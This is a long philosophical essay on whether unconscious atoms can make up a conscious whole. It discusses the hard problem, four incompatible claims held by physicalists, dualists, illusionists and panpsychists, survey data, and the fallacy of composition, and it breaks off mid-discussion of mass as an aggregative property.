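# The hard problem of consciousness and the inference from atoms to arrangements of atoms

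## Atoms, arrangements and the hard problem

A human brain consists of atoms, and on the ordinary view no single atom is conscious. A carbon atom in the visual cortex sees nothing, and a sodium ion entering a nerve cell feels no pain, yet the person sees things and feels pain. Colour raises a similar puzzle, since a ripe tomato is red but none of its atoms is. In both cases, a whole seems to have a property that its atoms lack. Some people conclude that the property must belong to the atoms in combination. Others conclude that atoms without the property could never form a thing that has it, so either the atoms have it after all or a conscious being is more than atoms.

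The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in 1995. It may support the inference from atoms to arrangements of atoms, block it or leave it undecided, depending on exactly what the inference is, and people easily confuse several versions of it.

### Atoms and arrangements

"Atom" here means any physical constituent of the world that physics finally takes to be basic. Electrons and quarks are the usual candidates. The atoms of chemistry have parts, so they are not basic, but they work well enough as examples. This meaning is close to the ancient one. In *Consciousness, Atomism, and the Ancient Greeks*, Colin McGinn describes the ancient atoms as imperceptible units of relatively few kinds, with no smaller parts, whose combinations give rise to everything we observe.

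A careless definition of the atom would settle in advance whether atoms can be conscious. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, Goff considers how strictly to define "physical ultimates". If an ultimate is defined as a thing whose properties are all specified by physics, and physics does not specify experience, then no ultimate is conscious. Goff requires only that physics specify some of an ultimate's properties, such as its mass, charge and spin. This looser definition is the one to use here because it leaves open whether an electron has further properties, so the claim that no atom is conscious could turn out to be false.

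An arrangement is a group of atoms together with their properties, their spatial and causal relations, and their changes over time. Brains, tomatoes and clouds of gas are all arrangements. The word refers to the concrete thing, including its atoms, not to an abstract pattern that other atoms might share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses David Lewis's example of a picture made only of dots and blanks on a grid. The picture can be cluttered even though no single dot is. Two such pictures cannot differ in how cluttered they are unless some point on the grid has a dot in one and a blank in the other.

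Dots on paper have only positions, but a snapshot of the position of every atom in a brain would leave out much of the brain's arrangement. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) points out that solids, liquids and gases differ in the arrangement of their atoms, not the types of atom, and he counts how matter behaves over time as part of that arrangement. A name engraved on a gold ring is still there years later, while one traced on the surface of a pond vanishes within a second. Consciousness also comes and goes while the brain's materials stay much the same. According to *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023), a review of physical approaches to consciousness, waking, dreamless sleep and coma correspond to different patterns of particles.

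The definition also includes all the properties of the atoms, even any unknown to physics. If electrons had some faint experience, that experience would be part of every arrangement that contained them.

### Phenomenal consciousness

The hard problem concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for a subject to be in it, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel in 1974. There is something it is like to see red, hear a clarinet, smell mothballs or be in pain, but presumably nothing it is like to be a pillow. People also use "conscious" in other senses, as when they call a creature conscious because it is awake, a thought conscious because its owner can report it, or an action conscious because it is deliberate.

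The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines a thing as conscious if it has any experience, no matter how basic. A mouse therefore counts as fully as a person does, though its experience is far less rich. This makes "No atom is conscious" a strong claim. It means that there is nothing at all that it is like to be an atom, not just that atoms have no thoughts or hopes, which hardly anyone believes they have.

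### The easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) separated the question of experience from other questions about consciousness, which he called the easy problems. These include explaining how a brain integrates information, focuses attention and controls behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. They are easy because each concerns a function, broadly a causal role in producing behaviour, and finding the mechanism that performs a function is enough to explain it.

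To explain a person's ability to report their own mental states, we would specify how the brain retrieves information about its internal states and makes it available for speech. This would be most of the explanation, because the ability to report is just the capacity to do these things. Chalmers called this problem "easy" only in a relative sense, and he expected the details to take a century or two to work out.

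The hard problem is to explain why the brain's processing comes with experience. When light strikes a retina, the visual system discriminates and categorizes it, and the person has a sensation of vivid red. Why does the sensation occur, when the same processing might have gone on without any experience? Chalmers compares this question with one about genes. A gene is simply whatever stores and transmits hereditary information, so someone who grants that biologists have explained how DNA does this, but complains that they have not explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word. Someone who grants that scientists have explained how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask, without making that kind of mistake, how the information is experienced.

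Chalmers applies the same test to a theory proposed by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They had suggested that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because these might bind separate pieces of information, such as the colour and shape of one object. Chalmers allows that the oscillations might explain binding, but the theory does not address why binding should feel like anything. Philosophers call the apparent break between the binding and the feeling the explanatory gap.

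Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Angry Atoms* works through a version of the easy problems in terms of atoms. If people consist of something like little billiard balls, how could billiard balls be angry? Yudkowsky sets aside subjective experience, and with it the hard problem, at the start. He addresses only angry behaviour, using a chess program as an analogy. The program lists the moves it could make, its opponent's possible replies and its own replies to those. It scores the furthest positions it reaches, perhaps by counting the pieces, and traces back from the best of them to a move it can make now. The machine as a whole computes a plan, although no transistor in it plans anything. Yudkowsky insists that the explanation lies in these steps, and that merely saying anger is made out of atoms would explain nothing.

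Some philosophers doubt that there is a separate problem to set aside. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers divides his materialist critics into two groups. "Type-A" materialists hold that nothing remains to explain once science has explained the mind's functions. "Type-B" materialists accept that a further question remains but argue that materialism can accommodate it.

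Chalmers calls it undeniable that some organisms have experience, and he reports wide agreement that experience arises from a physical basis. He asks how and why it does. Tegmark, a physicist, takes it as a "hard fact" that some arrangements of particles, such as a brain, feel conscious while others, such as a pillow, do not, and he asks which physical properties make the difference. He starts from the claim that brains are conscious arrangements, whereas other writers argue for or against it.

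### Four inferences

Four patterns of inference recur in these arguments. Let F be any property, such as being red or being conscious. Let *a* stand for atoms, *w* for arrangements and *x* for anything. The sign ¬ means "not", and ∴ means "therefore".

| Inference | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | No atom is F. Therefore some arrangement is F. | ¬F*a* for every *a* ∴ F*w* for some *w* |
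| Argument by elimination | No atom is F. Something is F. Everything is an atom or an arrangement of atoms. Therefore some arrangement is F. | ¬F*a* for every *a*; F*x* for some *x*; every *x* is an *a* or a *w* ∴ F*w* for some *w* |
| Negative composition | No atom in this whole is F. Therefore the whole is not F. | ¬F*a* for every *a* in *w* ∴ ¬F*w* |
| Inference from whole to part | This whole is F. Therefore some atom in it is F. | F*w* ∴ F*a* for some *a* in *w* |

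The direct inference is the argument by elimination without the premises that people are conscious and that there is nothing but atoms. The two arguments are hard to tell apart in conversation, because a speaker who thinks both premises are obvious may not state them.

Negative composition and the inference from whole to part look like rivals, since one ends with an unconscious brain and the other with a conscious atom. Both depend on a single conditional:

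> If no atom in *w* is F, then *w* is not F.

By ordinary logic this is equivalent to "if *w* is F, then some atom in *w* is F". People who accept this claim about how wholes depend on their parts can still reach different conclusions, depending on which fact they are sure of. Someone who is sure that atoms are not conscious will conclude that the brain is not conscious, while someone who is sure that the brain is conscious will conclude that some of its atoms are.

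In a thread called *The real problem of consciousness*, a contributor to an online philosophy forum presents the conditional as a choice. The contributor argues that since brains consist of atoms, either atoms are conscious, or they are disposed to be, or brains cannot be conscious. Anything else, in the contributor's view, would be "alchemy". Certain that conscious states exist, the contributor concludes that either each of us is a single conscious atom or conscious states belong to something that is not physical.

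The conditional is also incompatible with the argument by elimination. If some arrangement is conscious and no atom is, then the conditional is false of consciousness, so anyone who keeps the conditional has to reject at least one of that argument's premises.

### Who uses them

The argument by elimination comes naturally to physicalists. Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, much as the dots in Lewis's picture fix how cluttered it is. Tegmark similarly assumes that consciousness is a property of certain physical systems, with no "secret sauce" added. Scientific writers often reach the same conclusion by analogy, without setting out the premises. *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* observes that wetness depends only on the arrangement of the molecules and applies the point to consciousness.

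Negative composition is more closely associated with dualism, the view that conscious subjects or conscious properties are something over and above the physical. The blog post *building blocks* (2007) gives a critic's version of the argument: all the parts of the brain are devoid of mind, so the brain is too, and since minds exist, they must be separate from the brain. This is an argument for substance dualism, on which the thing that thinks and feels is non-physical. Property dualists do not need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines their view as holding that every particular thing is physical, and that some physical things, including human beings, have psychological properties distinct from any physical property. In Goff's account, property dualists supplement the physical facts with laws linking the physical to experience. So a property dualist can accept that a certain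 arrangement of atoms is conscious while denying that the physical facts alone make it so.

A claim close to negative composition also appears in discussions of colour. Mitchell Porter's *State your physical account of experienced color* asserts that physics does not contain the colours we see, and extends this claim from the entities physicists talk about to anything that could be made from them.

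Panpsychists, who hold that some or all fundamental physical things have a simple form of consciousness, favour the inference from whole to part. Their view implies that the smallest parts of a rock may be conscious, not that the rock itself is. They don't usually apply the inference to every kind of experience. It would yield an atom that sees a tomato if F were "sees a tomato", but only an atom with some kind of experience, presumably very unlike ours, if F were "has some experience or other". McGinn finds an ancient parallel in Anaxagoras, who wondered how hair could grow from a head with no hair inside it and answered that the scalp, and the bread that nourishes it, must already contain tiny portions of hair.

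Philosophers seldom rely on the bare inference. Nagel in 1979 and Galen Strawson in 2006 both argued from the existence of conscious organisms that basic matter contains something mental, or at least more than physical. But both used further premises about what a whole's properties can intelligibly come from. The bare inference is more common among amateurs. In a physics forum thread, *Are Atoms and Inanimate Objects Conscious or Self-Aware?*, one participant wondered whether atoms are conscious because brains are made of them, and another replied by asking whether a dandelion's atoms are yellow.

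Illusionism holds that phenomenal consciousness, as we conceive it, only seems to exist, and so rejects a premise that the other three positions share. Keith Frankish, its best-known defender, concedes in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that people have a strong intuition that phenomenal consciousness is real, but he thinks the rational policy is not to trust it, given how little we know from neuroscience so far. An illusionist can therefore agree with the conclusion of negative composition, that no brain is phenomenally conscious, without inferring it from any fact about atoms.

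## The argument by elimination

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The direct inference from "no atom is F" to "some arrangement of atoms is F" is invalid. No atom is a ghost, but it does not follow that some arrangement of atoms is. No atom is a perpetual motion machine or a square circle either, and no arrangement of atoms could be one.

The inference looks better when F is "red" or "wet", because then the conclusion is true. But we learn that tomatoes are red by looking at them, and nobody could work it out from the fact that no atom is red alone. Likewise, anyone who moves from "no atom is conscious" to "some arrangement is conscious" is relying on other beliefs about people and what they are made of.

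### The missing premises

The inference fails for ghosts because there are none, so it needs the premise that something is F. Even with that premise, it fails for prime numbers. No atom is a prime number and 7 is one, but no arrangement of atoms is a prime number. The argument therefore also needs the premise that everything is an atom or an arrangement of atoms.

If numbers exist, that premise is false as it stands. Restricting it to concrete things fixes this. In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) takes concrete things to be whatever is located in space and time, or at least in time. From here on, "something" and "everything" cover only concrete things.

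With both premises added, the direct inference becomes the argument by elimination, which is valid. Since something is F, we can call one such thing *c*. Everything is an atom or an arrangement, so *c* is one or the other. It cannot be an atom, because it is F and no atom is F. So *c* is an arrangement, and some arrangement is F.

The proof is the same whatever F is. People who believe in ghosts and also believe that only atoms and their arrangements exist have to conclude that ghosts are arrangements of atoms.

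### Four claims that cannot all be true

Put "conscious" for F and add the principle that dualists and panpsychists often rely on, and the result is a set of four claims:

1. No atom is conscious.
2. Something is conscious.
3. Everything is an atom or an arrangement of atoms.
4. No arrangement of unconscious atoms is conscious.

Claim 4 is the conditional behind negative composition, applied to consciousness. Each of the four claims has some appeal, but they cannot all be true. As proved above, claims 1 to 3 imply that some arrangement of atoms is conscious. Its atoms are all unconscious by claim 1, and claim 4 rules out a conscious arrangement of unconscious atoms. So if any three of the claims are true, the remaining one is false.

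| Claims kept | What follows | Who typically accepts this result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Some arrangement of unconscious atoms is conscious, so claim 4 is false. | Most physicalists, and many property dualists |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Something conscious is neither an atom nor an arrangement, so claim 3 is false. | Substance dualists |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Nothing is conscious, so claim 2 is false. | Illusionists |
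| 2, 3 and 4 | Some atom is conscious, so claim 1 is false. | Panpsychists |

For the bottom row, claims 2 and 3 imply that the conscious thing is either an atom or an arrangement of atoms. If it is an arrangement, claim 4 requires at least one of its atoms to be conscious.

Illusionists hold that nothing is phenomenally conscious, so for them claim 4 is trivially true. One can also reject more than one claim. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion but also rejects physicalism.

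Nobody can consistently be very confident of all four claims. Since at least one of them is false, a person's doubts about them must add up to at least 100%:

> P(¬1) + P(¬2) + P(¬3) + P(¬4) ≥ 1

Someone who is 95% sure of each of claims 1, 2 and 3 has doubts about them that add up to only 15 percentage points, and so must be at least 85% sure that claim 4 is false. But someone who is 90% sure of claim 4, that unconscious atoms could never form a conscious thing, must have doubts about the other three that add up to at least 90 points. The strength of the argument by elimination therefore depends on how strong the case for its premises is compared with the case for claim 4.

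### Is anything conscious?

Illusionists reject claim 2, though it may seem too obvious to discuss. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) introduces the view by asking how we should react to someone who seemed to move objects by thought alone. We could accept the power as real and either revise physics or look for known forces behind it, or we could suspect a trick and try to find out how it worked. Frankish takes the last approach to phenomenal consciousness.

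According to Frankish, a person looking at a tomato is in a brain state with complicated physical properties. Introspection, our ability to observe our own mental states, gives us only a partial and distorted picture of these properties, and we mistake them for a simple, private feel of redness that does not exist. He borrows an analogy from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A Penrose triangle is a solid figure that cannot exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory designed an ungainly object that looks exactly like one from a single angle.

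Frankish offers two main arguments. The first concerns why people believe they are conscious. If we could fully explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that UFOs exist, we would have good reason to discount the belief. Many opponents of physicalism grant that physical processes in the brain explain everything people say about their own consciousness. A philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that lacks consciousness, would insist just as firmly that it was conscious, so our insistence is poor evidence that we are. Frankish takes this argument from Chalmers, who sees its force but does not accept it. The second argument is that when a property resists physical explanation and we can detect it from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

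In the online discussion *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish compares illusionism to a psychological explanation of why people believe in ghosts. For an illusionist, then, the inference "no atom is conscious, so some arrangement is" fails in the same way as the inference about ghosts.

Strawson replies that consciousness is the one thing that cannot merely seem to exist. If it seems to someone that they are having a rich experience of a Beethoven quartet, then they are having one, whatever brain mechanism lies behind it. In *The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay for The New York Review of Books, he called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. Any illusion of consciousness, he wrote, is "already and necessarily an actual instance" of consciousness.

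The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Strawson's targets, replied in a letter that he had never denied consciousness: "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". He denied only that we are directly acquainted with special properties of experience, which philosophers call qualia. In his view, having an experience does not reveal its essential nature, any more than having cancer reveals the nature of cancer. Strawson responded by quoting Dennett's earlier claims that "we're all zombies" and that "there are no real seemings". He concluded that Dennett still used the word "consciousness" but denied the existence of what it refers to.

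Much of this dispute depends on the meaning of "seem". The word can describe an experience, as when a stick half under water looks bent, or a judgement, as when it seems that a shop will be shut. If seeming to be in pain means having a painful experience, Strawson is right that nobody could seem to be in pain without consciousness, but illusionists deny that anything seems to us in that sense. If it means representing oneself as being in pain, illusionists agree that we do this, but Frankish argues that a brain could represent itself as having a feel that it lacks. So Strawson's reply does not refute illusionism from premises that illusionists accept.

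Strawson would say that it does not have to, because nothing is more certain than the existence of experience, and any theory that conflicts with it must be wrong. Frankish answers that such certainty would require direct contact with experience, with no causal process involved, since any causal process can go wrong. But whatever we think, say or remember about our experiences depends on causal processes in the brain, so even if we had such contact, it could not make our beliefs about experience certain.

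This is a good reason to doubt that claim 2 is infallible, but a claim can be well supported without being infallible. Illusionists also need to explain how a system with no phenomenal consciousness could represent itself in a way that amounts to everything we know as a toothache. Frankish calls this the illusion problem and does not claim to have solved it. Tartaglia worries that the physicalist version of illusionism undermines the evidence from which we built our physical picture of the world. Until someone solves the illusion problem, a person with a toothache has more reason to accept claim 2 than to abandon it.

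A version of the argument by elimination works even if illusionists are right. Frankish also uses "conscious" in a broader sense, for states such as seeing and hurting, whether or not they have a phenomenal feel. Illusionists agree that people are conscious in this sense. They can therefore make the same argument and conclude that some arrangements of atoms see things and hurt, without concluding anything about phenomenal consciousness.

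### Is there anything besides atoms and their arrangements?

Substance dualists accept that people are conscious but reject claim 3. The best-known argument against them starts from the effects of experience. Suppose a headache makes Anna reach for an aspirin. The argument runs:

- Anna's headache causes her arm to move.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical.
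- The movement of her arm does not have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
- Therefore her headache is not something separate from the physical causes of the movement.

Her arm moved because muscles contracted, and they contracted because signals arrived along nerves from her brain. Those signals came from other brain activity, which had its own physical causes. If closure is true, no step in this chain needs a non-physical headache to cause it. Frankish treats this as a problem for anyone who thinks consciousness is non-physical, and *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* makes the same objection.

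Claim 3 requires one more step, from "physical" to "an atom or an arrangement of atoms". Strawson similarly assumes that everything physical consists of "ultimates", which might be particles, fields or strings. He adds that cosmology gives some reason to think there is only one basic thing, perhaps spacetime itself. Claim 3 would then need rewording, but this would not help a dualist, because people would be features of that one physical thing.

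Dualists can deny any of the three premises. In *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, Forstmann and Burgmer define interactionism as the form of substance dualism in which mind and body affect each other. Interactionists deny causal closure. They can point out that physicists test their laws mainly on systems without minds, so the tests do not show that the same laws account for everything that happens in a thinking brain. The conservation of energy does not settle the matter either, because it applies to a system that nothing outside is acting on, and the dispute is over whether something outside is acting on the brain.

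This answer is consistent, but it commits interactionists to predicting that prior physical events do not fix even the probabilities of some physical events in the brain. Neuroscientists have explained much of what nerve cells do by chemistry and electricity and have found no such event. But they have not traced every cause of even one deliberate action, so the case for closure is an extrapolation, though from a long run of successes.

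Epiphenomenalists accept closure and deny that experiences have physical effects. On their view, the brain produces Anna's headache, but the headache does not move her arm. In the forum thread *The real problem of consciousness*, one participant objected that torturers and the Spanish Inquisition had always known that conscious states have causal powers. An epiphenomenalist would answer that the torturer's victim talks because of the brain activity that accompanies the pain. But then brain activity, not consciousness, must also have caused the epiphenomenalist's own statement that people are conscious. Frankish exploits this situation in his comparison with UFOs.

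One could also deny the third premise and say that the headache and the brain activity are each sufficient to move the arm. Every deliberate action would then have two independent causes that matched only by coincidence, unless a further law coordinated them.

Causal closure therefore gives claim 3 good support but does not prove it. It is equally a problem for property dualists, who accept claim 3 and hold that Anna is an arrangement of atoms with a non-physical property. They too have to explain how that property could move her arm.

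### What the conclusion leaves open

Suppose that claims 1 to 3 are true and some arrangement of atoms is conscious. If the proof starts from the fact that Anna is conscious, it concludes that she is an arrangement of atoms. But her atoms form many overlapping arrangements, including her body, her brain and various parts of her brain, and the proof doesn't show which one she is. It also doesn't show whether flies or worms are conscious.

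The argument also does not explain consciousness. A detective who clears one of only two suspects knows who committed the crime but may have no idea how. Similarly, someone can rule out atoms as the conscious things without knowing anything about how a brain works. As Yudkowsky insisted about anger, saying that something is made of atoms does not explain it.

People often state the conclusion as "the arrangement must be conscious." Here "must" means only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that any arrangement exactly like Anna's would have to be conscious too. Someone who thinks a zombie duplicate of Anna is possible can therefore accept the whole argument, as long as they agree that Anna herself is conscious.

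Finally, there are at least three ways to understand the statement that an arrangement is conscious:

- **Identity.** Anna's headache is a certain kind of activity in her brain, as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge.
- **Constitution.** The activity of her atoms makes up the headache, much as a lump of bronze makes up a statue. Many philosophers think that the statue and the lump are different things, since the lump could survive melting and the statue could not.
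- **Production.** Activity in her brain causes the headache, which is something further, as a fire causes smoke.

Strawson does not distinguish the first two when he writes that matter organized as it is in our brains constitutes experience and "literally is" experience. Production fits less easily with the argument. If the brain produced the headache as a separate non-physical thing, claim 3 would be false, because the headache would be neither an atom nor an arrangement of atoms. If the brain produced only a new property of itself, claim 3 could still be true, since it concerns things and not their properties.

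A property dualist can accept both the premises and the conclusion, so the argument by elimination does not establish physicalism. Physicalists need the stronger premise that the physical properties of atoms and the relations between them fix every property of an arrangement, including its consciousness.

### Where the hard problem comes in

None of the argument's premises concerns how difficult consciousness is to explain, so the proof is equally good whether or not anyone ever solves the hard problem. It works equally well for digestion, which poses no hard problem. No atom digests, something does, and so, given claim 3, some arrangement of atoms digests. The hard problem does depend on claim 2, since there would be no experience to explain if nothing were conscious, but claim 2 can be true whether experience is easy or hard to explain.

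So the hard problem does not support the step from atoms to arrangements. It serves mainly as evidence for claim 4. If no description of unconscious atoms could explain why they give rise to experience, perhaps they never do. That inference needs its own defence, and even if it succeeds, it does not settle which of the other claims to give up. Dualists use the hard problem against claim 3, panpsychists use it against claim 1, and Frankish treats it as a sign that claim 2 is false.

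Some psychologists doubt that the sense of a hard problem is good evidence about consciousness. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness Isn't "Hard"*, argues that this sense comes partly from psychological biases. She reports that in some scenarios people think of consciousness as something physical that registers in the brain. The four studies in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* found that the intuition that experience cannot be reduced to physical processes is not widespread. These results bear on how much weight to give the intuition, but they do not answer an argument such as Chalmers's, which rests on the difference between explaining a function and explaining an experience.

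### What philosophers and other people believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey roughly indicates how many philosophers reject each of the four claims. It covered academic philosophers in the main English-speaking countries and those elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,020 of them answered the question "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?", for which they could choose more than one answer.

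| Answer | Accept or lean towards it | Chose only this answer | Claim usually rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.5% | 4 |
| Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% | 3 or 4 |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | 11.5% | 4 |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% | 3.8% | 2 |

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Together they make up 41% of respondents, counting only those who chose a single answer. They are the largest group that clearly rejects claim 4, but not a majority. The number who reject claim 3 is uncertain, because "dualism" includes both substance and property dualists. Eliminativism was the closest option to illusionism, although Frankish dislikes the label. He also thinks that many physicalist theories are illusionist, though their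 proponents don't admit it. If he is right, more respondents are illusionists than the 4.5% who chose eliminativism.

Another question was whether there is a hard problem of consciousness. Of the 998 people who answered, 62.4% accepted or leaned towards "yes" and 29.8% towards "no". On the general question about the mind, which 1,733 people answered, 51.9% favoured physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism. If the two groups had similar views, at least 14% of philosophers favour physicalism and also think there is a hard problem, so they evidently do not think the problem refutes physicalism.

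The survey also asked which groups have "some members" that are conscious, and 1,092 philosophers responded. Only 2.0% accepted or leaned towards conscious particles, while 89.1% rejected or leaned against them, so claim 1 has very wide support. Oddly, fewer people accepted conscious particles than chose panpsychism, perhaps because some panpsychists attribute experience to fields or to the universe as a whole. The two questions also did not go to exactly the same people. Philosophers disagree much more about which arrangements are conscious: 95.2% accepted adult humans, 88.6% cats, 65.3% fish, 34.5% flies and 24.2% worms.

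Scientists who study consciousness also disagree with one another. In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues questioned 166 researchers who attended a specialist conference in 2018 or 2019. About 61% thought that we have phenomenal experience beyond what we can access in thought, which is hard to reconcile with illusionism. The respondents did not choose between the metaphysical positions in the table above, so the two surveys are not directly comparable.

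More recent surveys of the general public suggest that claim 3 has less support outside philosophy departments. In four studies published online in December 2025, Forstmann and Burgmer measured the beliefs of 1,074 people. Participants most strongly endorsed interactionism, non-reductive physicalism and mystical monism, the view that mind and matter are both expressions of a single universal consciousness. These are rival theories, but participants rated them separately and could agree with more than one. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether each consists of something physical. Most participants treated digestion as physical, but they were divided about consciousness. Those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul were more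 likely to regard consciousness as non-physical.

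## The fallacy of composition

Critics of negative composition usually reply that anyone who uses it commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of inferring that a whole has a feature merely because its parts have it. Even if all the atoms in a brain are unconscious, they point out, it does not follow that the brain is unconscious.

Negative composition fits this definition if we count the lack of a property as a feature. "No atom in the brain is conscious, so the brain is not conscious" then becomes "every atom in the brain is unconscious, so the brain is unconscious". The rewording matters because an inference from parts to whole can be valid for a property but not for its absence. Perhaps a whole must be F if all its parts are F, but can also be F when none of them is.

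### Three mistakes with one name

The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro has written several papers on the fallacy. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, separates three mistakes that writers on logic have run together:

- Applying a word to things one at a time (distributively) and then to all of them together (collectively). A bus uses more petrol than a car, so buses use more petrol than cars.
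- Moving from the parts of a thing to the whole thing. Every part of a machine is light, so the machine is light.
- Moving from the members of a group to the group. One farmer gains by grazing his cattle on common land, so all the farmers would gain if they all did it.

The inference from atoms to brains goes from parts to a whole, and people can confuse "each" with "all together" when they make it. "Anna's atoms are not conscious" could mean that no single atom is conscious, which nearly everyone accepts, or that the atoms together are not conscious, which is disputed. Accepting the first claim does not commit someone to the second.

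In *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, Govier examines how we attribute beliefs and attitudes to committees, crowds and nations, and observes that no group is conscious in the literal sense that a person is. If she is right, something made up entirely of conscious members can still lack consciousness. This is a reason for caution about panpsychism, which requires the experiences of many atoms to make up the experience of one person, but it does not support the argument from unconscious atoms to an unconscious brain.

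### From Aristotle to Whately

Aristotle discussed composition in two works, and in one of them, *Sophistical Refutations*, he treats it as a trick of language. ICAR's reference entry *Composition and Division* explains his example that a person can write while not writing. This is true if it means that people keep the ability to write while doing something else, and absurd if it means that they can write and not write at the same time.

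In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle is concerned with things as well as words. One of his examples is the argument that Orestes was right to kill his mother, who had killed his father, because it is right that a woman who kills her husband should die and right that a son should avenge his father. Aristotle doubts that the two together make a right act. He also criticizes people who argue that one good thing cannot consist of two bad things. Their argument is close to negative composition, with "good" in place of "conscious". Table salt is a counterexample to a similar argument about poison. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst note in *The fallacies of composition and division* that sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but the compound they form is edible.

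*The Fallacy of Composition* (Gough and Daniel, 2009) traces the modern idea of the fallacy to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle may have committed it himself in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he suggests that a human being must have a function because the eye, the hand and the foot each have one. Fallacy Files' *Composition* uses this passage as its main example. An organ's function is what it does to help the whole organism live, so the whole organism cannot have a function in that sense.

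*Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* (Finocchiaro, 2013) traces the confusion between "each" and "all together" back to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. The English logician Richard Whately discussed the fallacy of composition by name in his *Elements of Logic* (1826) and wrote that no fallacy was more common or more likely to deceive. Others have thought it rare. Howard Kahane complained in a 1973 textbook that authors had to invent trivial examples because serious ones were so hard to find.

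Finocchiaro did find some serious examples of the fallacy. One is Aristotle's argument that because pieces of earth naturally fall straight towards the centre, the whole Earth naturally moves towards the centre too. Galileo asked which centre he meant. If Aristotle meant the centre of the universe, he was assuming what he had to prove. If he meant the centre of the Earth, the premise is true but the conclusion cannot be true, since the Earth cannot fall towards its own centre.

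### When a property passes from parts to whole

Some arguments from parts to wholes are good. If all the parts of a chair are brown, the chair is brown, and if all the parts of a desk are metal, the desk is metal. William Rowe used these examples in a 1962 article, which Gough and Daniel discuss. He concluded that nobody can define the fallacy by the form of the argument, because good and bad arguments share a form. For this reason, Finocchiaro calls any inference from parts to whole an "argument from composition" and leaves open whether it is a mistake.

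The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a property expansive if a whole must have it whenever all its parts do. Fallacy Files gives visibility as an example: if every part of a thing is visible, so is the thing. Invisibility is not expansive, because visible things consist of atoms, which are too small to see.

Goodman's term "expansive" describes properties that pass from parts to wholes, but it does not provide a way to identify them. Calling unconsciousness expansive amounts to asserting that no arrangement of unconscious atoms is conscious, which is the claim that needs an argument. The term also does not specify which parts to consider. Anna's atoms are invisible, but her hands, which are also parts of her, are visible. If all her parts were invisible, including her hands, head and trunk, presumably she would be too. A property may therefore pass from large parts to a whole but not from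 atoms to the same whole.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst propose that a property passes from parts to whole only if it is both absolute and independent of structure. Relative properties involve a comparison, as when we call a mouse big because it is big for a mouse. "Light" is relative, so a farm machine built entirely from light parts may still be heavy. Being white or wooden is absolute because it involves no such comparison. A property is independent of structure if it doesn't depend on how the parts fit together. Green peas make a green heap however we pile them, but edible ingredients make an edible meal only if someone combines them in the right way.

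Even relative properties sometimes pass from parts to whole. Ritola (2009), in *Commentary on Gough & Daniel*, points out that "soft" is a relative term, yet a mattress with only soft parts will probably be soft. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2009), in *The fallacies of composition and division revisited*, accept that "light" can transfer in this way if the comparison stays fixed. For example, a racing bike is lighter than the usual racing bike if all its parts are lighter than the usual parts. They also warn that it can be hard to tell whether a property depends on structure. A salad of natural ingredients is natural, but a shampoo of natural ingredients may not be, because manufacturing may change them chemically.

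William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, considered what it would take for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls this condition aggregativity. A property of a whole is aggregative if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for similar ones.
2. It changes only in amount, not in kind, when we add or remove parts.
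3. It stays the same when we take the whole apart and put it back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

A property that fails any of these conditions depends on how the parts are organized. Wimsatt calls such properties emergent, which he says is how most scientists use the word. An emergent property in this sense can still be fully explained in terms of the parts and their relations. Aggregative properties are rare. In a later paper, Wimsatt says that nearly all the known ones are fundamental physical quantities that obey conservation laws, and that approximations can make other properties look aggregative.

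### Mass, shape, colour and invisibility

Mass comes closest to meeting all four conditions. To find the mass of a bag of sand, we can add up the masses of the grains in any order:

> mass of the whole = mass of part 1 + mass of part 2 + …

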